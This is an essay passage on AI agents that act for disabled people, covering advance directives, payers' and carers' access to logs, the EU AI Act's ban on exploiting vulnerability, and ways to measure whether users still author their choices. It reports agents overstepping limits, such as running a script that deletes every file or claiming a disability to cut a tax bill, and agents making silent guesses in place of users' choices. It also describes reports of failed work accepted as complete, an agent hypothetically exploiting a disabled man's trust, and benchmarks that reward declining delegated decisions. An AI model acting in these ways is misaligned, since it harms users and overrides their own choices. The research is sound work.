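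The agent cannot tell from the request whether the user is ill. But she has had episodes before, and when she is well she can say what she would want the agent to do during one.

### Instructions to a later self

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) tested such directives with 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been admitted to hospital against their will in the previous year. Half could have a peer worker help them write a directive. The peer workers were trained for the job and had been through mental distress and psychiatric care themselves. The other participants received their usual care and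 could write a directive if they wished.

In the group with peer workers, 54.6% wrote one, compared with 7.1% of the others. Over the next year, 27.0% of the peer worker group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. The share with any psychiatric admission, voluntary or compulsory, did not differ significantly between the groups. The peer worker group also scored higher on empowerment and recovery.

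The directives may not explain the whole result. The peer-worker group had about 25 fewer people with compulsory admissions than it would have had at the other group's rate, but only 29 of its members used their directive in a crisis. To account for the whole difference, the directives would have had to prevent a compulsory admission in nearly all of those cases. Talking through past crises with someone who had also been through them probably helped as well.

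*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two pooled analyses in which directives and similar plans cut involuntary admissions by 25% and 23%. But *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* mentions a randomised trial in which crisis plans had no effect on admissions or emergency visits, and argues that such trials seldom made sure staff could find and follow the plans.

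A self-binding directive goes further, because a person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the views of 565 people with the condition, of whom 82% supported such directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." The figures probably overstate support, because only about 6% of those on a charity's mailing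 list completed the survey, and undecided people were less likely to give reasons.

The main objection is that the later self also has a right to decide. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one opponent wrote. Another said mania made them happy and productive, and their most destructive behaviour came with depression. The UN disability committee supports advance planning but wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues think their findings challenge the committee's position, since many people want to arrange such treatment for themselves. That is a good argument for letting them, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who signed a directive and has since changed their mind.

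The objection is harder to meet because a directive is most useful at the first signs of an episode, when the person may still be able to decide. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) found that people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worried about how to judge capacity at that stage. Of the three countries, only the Netherlands has a law that explicitly provides for self-binding directives. There, an independent doctor must confirm that the person has capacity when writing one, and the directive must state when compulsory treatment should begin, how long it may last and when it must end. Even then, getting legal authorisation can take more than four weeks.

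### Could an agent hold such an instruction?

Scholten and colleagues report that people want directives to protect them from harms they define themselves, including financial harm. An agent could protect them by delaying a payment, which is far less drastic than detaining someone. While she is well, the woman might write, "If I ask to spend more than £1,000 in a week, wait ten days and ask me again. Offer to ring my sister." The rule would exempt rent, food, medicine and travel.

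The agent would not have to judge her state of mind, because the rule depends only on an amount and a date. But the rule would be useless if she could cancel it with one sentence at 3 am, so a cancellation would also have to take ten days. During those ten days she would not fully meet the last condition of authorship, which is being able to stop or change a decision. That seems acceptable because the delay is short, she designed it, and it lapses unless she renews it every six months. This would not justify an agent in blocking her spending indefinitely or reporting her to a hospital.

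A company could offer the same rule to everyone, including people who gamble or shop when they can't sleep, so the rule would pass the test of equal treatment. It would only partly protect the woman, because she could still buy the van without the agent. Someone who depends on an agent for every purchase couldn't get around the rule that way and might want a shorter wait.

Mouchabac and colleagues would give software a larger role. They think an AI should be able to modify a directive if necessary, and to add information about the patient's preferences in situations the directive does not cover. They also warn that if the AI infers the wrong preference, and this sways a clinician's judgement of whether the patient can decide, the patient's real wishes could be permanently rejected. They would let patients choose which signs an AI monitors, or refuse its involvement, and would not let it replace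 the patient, the clinician or the person the patient trusts.

An agent could also help people write a directive. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that 88% of 932 people with bipolar disorder wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent's help would produce the results that the French peer workers' help did.

### A relative who pays

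A father pays £40 a month for the AI device his adult daughter uses to speak. He wants to read its logs and approve anything she buys. No court has given him power over her affairs. The logs contain her messages to friends, her questions about contraception, and complaints about him.

Suppose a father asks the company that provides his daughter's assistive agent for access to its logs and a veto over her spending. If the company agrees, she will need his permission to spend her own money and won't be able to complain about him to the agent in private. In a survey about household robots, people expected third-party control to reduce their sense of agency more than automation would. The father's oversight might protect her if a stranger were trying to cheat her. But if he were the one taking her money, the logs would show him whom she had told, and he could use the veto to stop her from paying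 for a taxi to leave.

The agent should instead tell her what he has asked for and what he would be able to see, and give him nothing until she decides. Waiting also gives her time to talk to somebody else. She might share her monthly spending total but not her messages, or ask him to check purchases above £200 because she likes a second opinion. Declining on her behalf would protect her privacy but ignore her wishes if she wanted to share. If he threatens her, the agent could offer to contact an advocate she has chosen. Contacting one without her agreement might bring help, but it might also make things worse at home.

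Someone who pays for a user's communication device is entitled to know what it costs and to stop paying, but not to read her logs. A phone company, similarly, would not let a father listen to his adult son's calls because he paid the bill. However, being able to stop paying gives the payer power over the user, because she may be unable to speak without the device. She might agree to share her logs only to keep it, and no privacy setting can make that a free choice. Public funding would help, and the United Nations background note on AI and disability recommends that governments subsidise essential AI-powered assistive technology for people who can't afford it.

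### Carers, employers and makers

People other than relatives can also influence what a user asks for. One respondent in Gergel and colleagues' survey wondered how anyone would know that somebody had not "befriended that person for financial gain". Scholten and colleagues found concern about undue influence in all three countries. They suggest including a trusted or neutral person when someone writes a directive. An agent's user could also include such a person when setting important rules.

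A carer who knows a user's passcode can give the agent instructions in the user's name, and the log will record them as the user's own. Separate accounts would help, because the agent could then record who gave each instruction and limit what the carer may do. For example, a support worker might be able to add items to the user's shopping list but not see their bank balance. The agent should tell the user, in a form they can hear or read, who has access and what each person has looked at.

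The user should also be able to withdraw access at any time without giving a reason. This is hard for someone who needs the carer's help to open the settings. Permissions should expire unless the user renews them, and the user should have another way to end them, such as a voice command or a call to a support line. A user who is afraid of a carer may need to end access without the agent announcing it in front of the carer.

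An employer that pays for an employee's agent as a workplace adjustment could learn how often the employee rests, how long each email takes and what they delete before sending it. Colleagues who type their own emails may reveal none of this. The employer needs the finished work and reasonable security records. Employees also need a separate account for their private lives.

The influence of the agent's maker is harder to limit, because users can't remove the maker by changing a permission setting. The maker also decides which warnings and delays to apply. It might delay a payment to a user's friend "for safety" but let through an equally large payment to one of its own business partners. The same rules should apply to both payments.

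### The European ban and the United Nations

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
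- The system exploits a vulnerability due to one of those causes.
- The exploitation aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can therefore break the law without intending to. The harm can be financial, and the Commission adds that harm may be significant for a disabled person even if it would be minor for most people. Short-lived, reversible harm counts for less unless it happens often. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (DLA Piper, 2025).

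An agent could well meet all four conditions if it learned that a man with an intellectual disability agrees to anything it presents as a friend's advice, and used this to sell him a new subscription every month until he couldn't pay his rent. Steering a blind shopper towards a slightly more expensive bottle of water probably would not, because the harm is too small. An honest warning about an online friend should also fall outside the ban. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban does not cover "lawful persuasion", in which a system works openly and supports free and informed consent.

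The ban offers little protection against relatives and carers. A carer who stands over a man until he tells his agent to send money is exploiting him, but the AI system is only carrying out the payment. The ban also doesn't clearly cover overprotection. A company that blocked large purchases by disabled customers would be restricting them rather than exploiting them, and the customers would probably have to rely on discrimination law. The United Nations note points out that the disability convention obliges governments to act against discrimination by private companies too.

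The note's guidance on privacy is clear enough to settle the father's request. It interprets the convention as requiring that disabled people be able to make choices about their personal data and get support to understand, share and control it. It also cites a Human Rights Council resolution that calls for new technologies to respect disabled people's privacy. It advises industry to work with disabled people and check business practices against human rights, among other things. But it never mentions Article 12 or legal capacity, so it gives no guidance on when an agent may delay or refuse a user's request.

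## How can preserved authorship be measured?

A developer could follow good rules about asking, undoing and explaining and still not know whether the agent's users make their own choices. Most tests of computer-use agents record only whether the agent completed the task.

### Why task success is not enough

The sparkling-water order can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the shopper got the flavour she wanted and on who settled it.

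| | The shopper settled it | The agent settled it |
|---|---|---|
| **The outcome matched her preference** | She hears that lemon, peach and plain cost the same, asks for lemon and enjoys it | The agent adds lemon without telling her about the others, and she would have picked lemon |
| **The outcome did not match** | She picks peach to try something new and dislikes it | The agent adds plain without telling her about the others, and she would have picked lemon |

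All four orders put the cheapest sweetened sparkling water in the cart, so they would earn the same score for task success. Asking the shopper whether she likes the drink would not show who chose it. That measure would count the lemon as a success, though the agent only happened to pick a flavor she likes, and the peach as a failure, though she chose it herself.

Lucky guesses seem to be common. Chen and colleagues, who built *EgoUseBench*, reviewed agents' successes on requests that could refer to several objects. In 55 of 64 successes by GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao, the agent chose the right item while at least two possibilities were still open. The agent had received an answer that settled which item was meant in only three of the 64.

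An agent can also lose points by doing what its user asked. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 invented people, who asked nine agents for the same 74 web tasks in their own words. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when the invented people asked. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, the agent had stopped as requested, and the scoring program marked the task as a failure.

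### What each measure captures

Precision and recall measure how well an agent's pauses match the points where annotators think it should stop. An agent could match the annotators perfectly and still skip a choice that matters to one user. Precision also depends on how often decision points come up. Suppose an agent pauses in 70% of tasks that contain a decision point and in 30% of tasks that don't. If 50 of 100 tasks contain one, 35 of the agent's 50 pauses are justified, a precision of 70%. If only 10 tasks contain one, 7 of its 34 pauses are justified, and precision falls to 21% even though the agent behaves the same way. In the test of Morae by Peng and colleagues, half the tasks needed a pause, so its precision in daily use could be quite different.

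Counting questions is an even cruder measure, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was necessary. In the tests by Li and colleagues, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not help it complete more of the invented people's requests.

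An agent can also respond acceptably to a gap without pausing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses into asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. For a low-stakes choice that is easy to undo, a stated assumption may be all the user wants, but a recall score would count it as a missed pause.

Preference match is the share of outcomes that fit what the user wanted, and it depends on when researchers ask the user. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like an option more after selecting it. A shopper who has just received the lemon flavour may similarly decide that she wanted lemon. Researchers could have her rank the flavours on another day, before she knows which one the agent bought. Even then, an agent could match her preferences perfectly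 without ever asking her.

The first condition of authorship is knowing that options existed, but a rating scale measures this poorly. Someone who never heard about the peach and plain flavours can sincerely report being fully aware of her choices. It is better to read out several flavours after the order, some real and some invented, and ask which ones the shop had. Recognising an option is easier than recalling it, so this test is fairer to people with memory difficulties. Asking this also reveals that there were alternatives, so researchers should save the question for the end of the session.

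Sense-of-agency scales measure how much control people feel they have, which matters in itself. But *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative work with AI, notes that this feeling does not reliably reflect what a person contributed, and treats willingness to claim public credit as a separate measure. A user might feel in control of an agent that hides its choices well, or feel little control over a chore they deliberately delegated.

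Satisfaction can be even more misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Satisfaction also depends on what users can check. The invented users in *PersonaCUABench* judged 56% of failed actions complete when the agent reported back, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the website.

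The rate of accepted defaults measures how often users leave a suggestion unchanged. A high rate may mean that the suggestions are good, that users don't care, or that they have stopped reading. The approval rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code suggest that the rate also depends on the kind of question users are asked.

Researchers can measure how much a default matters by varying it at random. Suppose 80% of shoppers keep lemon when the form preselects lemon, and 70% of a similar group keep peach when the form preselects peach. Since 80 + 70 is 50 more than 100, at least half of all shoppers would keep whichever of the two the form preselected. Some of them may not mind which flavour they get, but the same result would be worrying for a choice they had said was important.

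Correction and reversal rates measure how often users change what an agent did, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that they approve. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and a researcher secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps, which many psychologists took to mean that people were blind to their own choices. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants mentioned them, and participants often later recognised swaps they had not mentioned.

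A user who hears the agent name the wrong flavour and doesn't object may have noticed the mistake and kept quiet. To interpret a correction rate, researchers need to know how many mistakes there were. They could plant 20 mistakes, count the corrections, and ask the user privately afterwards which others they had noticed. If the user corrected 6 and had noticed another 5, the agent needs to make its mistakes both easier to notice and easier to object to.

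Preserving authorship takes time and effort from the user, and both should be measured. With the fully automatic agent, blind participants averaged 56 seconds per task, less than half their time with Morae, but that figure excludes any later work to discover and replace an unwanted item. Researchers should time each task until the user is satisfied with the result. They should also record time spent waiting, listening, deciding and fixing mistakes separately, because someone may enjoy spending a minute choosing a coat but resent spending ten seconds dismissing a cookie notice. Effort needs its own measure, since a switch user can finish a task quickly and still be exhausted.

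The last measure is what users can still do without the agent. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests watching for fewer attempts to act independently, more distress when the agent is unavailable, and repeated delegation of decisions that the user could reasonably make. These signs are ambiguous when the user is disabled. A man with ALS may type less because his condition has progressed, and a woman who stops filling in inaccessible forms by hand may be glad to have stopped. Researchers should ask people which abilities they want to keep and test only those. They should also check whether people can get essential tasks done some other way if the agent is unavailable.

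*ComBodied Agents* advises reporting such measures separately, because in a single score an agent's speed could offset the user's loss of control. Hu and colleagues similarly want developers of agents for blind people to report how easily users can verify results and recover from errors, as well as how many tasks the agent completes.

### Why variety is not authorship

Peng and colleagues also measured how varied the participants' final choices were, using decision entropy:

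D = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of ending up with option x, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten shoppers order sparkling water. If all ten get lemon, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. If eight get lemon, one gets peach and one gets plain, the entropy with logarithms to base 2 is

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92

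If the three flavours are equally common, it is

−3 × (1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = log₂ 3 = 1.58

In the user study, the entropy was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with the fully automatic agent. Peng and colleagues interpreted higher entropy as a sign of greater diversity and autonomy. They didn't specify the logarithm's base, but 1.58 is the base-2 value for three equally common options. An agent that picked among three flavours at random, without mentioning any of them, would also score 1.58. If ten friends each heard the three flavours and asked for lemon, the entropy would be 0 even though each of them had chosen.

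The low figure for the automatic agent is still informative. The agent gave nearly everyone the same thing, while people using Morae made varied choices, so their tastes almost certainly differed.

A more useful statistic is mutual information, which measures how much a user's preference reveals about what they get. It is the total entropy in what users get minus the entropy that remains among users with the same preference. The table applies this to a large group in which a third of the shoppers prefer each flavour.

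| How the agent picks | Decision entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the top result | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 1.58 | 0 |
| Predicts every preference correctly from old orders | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Asks each shopper and follows the answer | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Mutual information exposes the random agent, but it cannot distinguish perfect prediction from asking.

### A fact the agent doesn't have

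Researchers can test whether an agent asks for a user's choice or predicts it by adapting the message-passing test once used on facilitated communication. They give the shopper a private description of tonight's guest, who arrives at seven, can't eat nuts, prefers peach drinks and likes to sit by the window. They pick the guest's favourite flavour at random for each trial, and the agent can't see the description. The shopper then asks the agent to order the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. She has little reason to mention peach until she learns that there are several flavours, so the guest's preference will probably affect the order only if the agent offers her the choice. If she mentions peach in her request, she has already chosen the flavour herself, so researchers should analyse that trial separately.

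Suppose the order matches the guest's taste in 24 of 30 trials, or 80%. Guessing would produce about 10 matches. Let s be the share of trials in which the fact reached the order, and assume that the agent guessed in the rest. Then

s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.8

which gives s = 0.7. The shopper's information therefore decided the flavour in about 70% of the trials.

Supporters who use the test to check one person's communication system need several trials. With three equally likely answers and 12 trials, guessing alone would produce 8 or more correct answers about 2% of the time. A low score would not prove that the person has nothing to say. They may have been tired or may have forgotten the fact, so the tester should try again with a picture that stays in view, or with a different switch.

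Passing the test shows that the user's knowledge can change what the agent does. But the test relies on the guest's taste rather than the shopper's own, and the shopper could pass by repeating "peach" without understanding how the bottles differ. The test therefore needs to be paired with questions about what she understood.

### Benchmarks for asking and for human agency

Existing benchmarks measure parts of preserved authorship. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 test messages and another marked the answers against a list of faults. The average score for clarifying questions was 24%. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest at the time, including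 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

The tests consist of one message and one reply, so they do not show what a model would do partway through a purchase. People also disagree about what supports human agency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual human raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others, and the marking model scored 0.58 against the human average. The benchmark also gives higher scores to models that decline to make an important decision even when the user has asked them to, although choosing to delegate can be an exercise of authorship. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

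In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 90 desktop tasks. The name of their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, refers to agents that pursue goals blindly, not to blind users. Thirty of the tasks leave something unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. There are two scripts, and agents often guess from the names and run the one that deletes every file. In another example, an agent claims a citizenship and a disability on the user's behalf to reduce a tax bill.

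Shayegani and colleagues designed unclear tasks to provoke AI agents into acting on bad assumptions. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 planned to do so in 74% of these tasks and did so in 43%, but the rates do not apply to everyday use because the tasks were designed to provoke this behaviour. Llama 3.2 11B planned to act on a bad assumption in 77% of the tasks but managed to in only 17%, the lowest rate of the nine. An agent can therefore appear to respect its users' choices because it is not capable enough to override them. Researchers should compare agents only on the tasks that each can complete.

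Benchmarks can also give agents too much credit for asking questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how agents in AM-Bench would have done if somebody had answered their questions. Completion rose by about 15 percentage points where the goal had been unclear or missing, but compliance with rules left out of the instructions rose by only 4.5 points. The agents seem to have been better at asking about what the user wanted done than about what the user wanted them to avoid.

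### Simulated users

Simulating users with language models is cheaper than recruiting people, and the models don't tire, but simulated users are unusually easy for an agent to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when the agent made mistakes. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A user who states every detail at the start leaves the agent fewer gaps to fill, so tests with simulated users may well underestimate how often agents make silent choices.

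Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that switching this model could change an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were least adequate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Simulations of disabled people have also performed poorly. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compares them with real people whose vision or hearing researchers had measured. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol played 56 people with low vision, using each person's diagnosis and eye-test results, and had to show the smallest print in which that person could read a sentence. The models mostly copied the letter size from the eye test, and none did better than a rule that assumed people could read sentences of that size. But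 people with damage to the centre of the retina can often identify single letters and still fail to read a sentence in the same print.

In another test, 14 models named objects in photographs. Blurring the photographs made the models less accurate, but telling them that their vision was blurred had no effect. Agent developers therefore can't assume that a model told to act as a blind shopper will miss what a blind shopper would miss.

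Simulating users also risks stereotyping them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) reports that identity predicted opinions much more strongly among simulated survey respondents than among real people. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a design tool concerned with cognitive diversity, uses simulation to expose a designer's assumptions but doesn't present the results as the views of neurodivergent people, which seems a sensible limit. A simple script can check that every button works from a keyboard, or that the agent will wait 90 seconds for an answer, before researchers take up participants' time.

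### A study with disabled people

A study of authorship could compare two versions of an agent that use the same model. One would silently fill gaps in the user's instructions, and the other would ask the user or follow their standing instructions. Participants would also do some tasks in their usual way, with a screen reader, a personal assistant or other support they rely on, so that researchers could tell whether either agent was an improvement.

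Disabled people should help to set the criteria before recruitment starts. A paid panel, including people with intellectual disabilities, would choose the tasks and decide how much extra time is acceptable in exchange for more control. Each participant would then use cards or recordings to sort everyday choices into "ask me", "tell me afterwards" and "don't bother me". The "ask me" choices would count as consequential for that person, so participants would not lose points for letting the agent decide things they don't mind leaving to it, such as the flavour of a drink.

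Participants would come from four groups: blind screen-reader users, people who operate a computer by switch or eye gaze, people who speak through AAC, and people with intellectual disabilities. Someone who belongs to several groups would join the one that matches their main way of using the agent. Consent forms, questions and rating scales would need easy-read, spoken and picture versions. A supporter could help a participant understand and answer, but could not answer for them.

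The tasks would use copies of a shop, a travel site and a benefits form, so that no mistake costs anyone money. Researchers can create a decision point by removing details from a complete request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by deleting words such as "black" and "leather" from shopping instructions. Researchers can also create a tie between options on the website, which the user could not have foreseen. Some tasks should contain no decision point, to show whether the agent asks needless questions. Participants should receive a situation or a picture and make the request in their own words, because a prepared script would hide the gaps that people naturally leave.

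The main result would be the share of each participant's "ask me" choices that they authored. A choice would count as authored if the participant recognised the real alternatives, could explain the difference that mattered to them, made the choice personally or by their own rule, and had a usable chance to stop the agent. Researchers would also record the other measures, and should ask separately whether the result was poor and whether the agent did something without permission. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) draws this distinction in a study of students using an agent.

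Because everyone tries both versions, in random order, researchers can compare each person with themselves. The approximate number of people needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements, which measures how much they vary between people. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose asking raises the share of authored choices by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Then d is 0.5 and n is 31.4, which a correction for small samples raises to 34.

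| What the study should detect | People who finish | People to recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-point improvement across all participants | 34 | 43 |
| A 15-point improvement in each of the four groups | 136 | 172 |
| A 15-point difference between two groups' improvements | 128 | 160 |

The standard deviation of 30 is a guess that a pilot study should check. If it were 40, the study in the first row would need almost 60 people to complete it. Under the original assumptions, a study of ten people, the size of Morae's user test, could reliably detect only improvements of about 30 points or more.

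After the first session, participants would use one version at home for six weeks, with a spending limit, and then repeat the planted tasks with new details. By then, some may be saying yes to the agent's questions without listening, or may have replaced careful rules with "just buy whatever". Others may have written rules that save them time and still produce what they want. Researchers should also ask what people kept away from the agent, since participants in the three-week study by Kodandaram and colleagues avoided using it for banking and passwords. Anyone who named an ability they wanted to keep could try it again without the agent, but nobody should have to give up a communication device for a test.

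Participants need a way to stop that doesn't depend on the agent or on speech, and researchers should learn beforehand how each person shows distress. The study should pause for everyone if an agent spends real money beyond its limit, reveals private information or ignores a request to stop. A safety group with disabled members would decide whether to resume. People who have spent years being tested may reasonably dislike being tricked, so participants should agree to any planted mistakes in advance and hear about each one afterwards. The panel could also reject planted mistakes altogether.

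Good early results are a weaker reason to stop. If there is no real effect, a team that checks its data five times and stops as soon as a result passes the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of announcing one. The team should fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. The panel should also decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as any one group losing control while the overall average improves.
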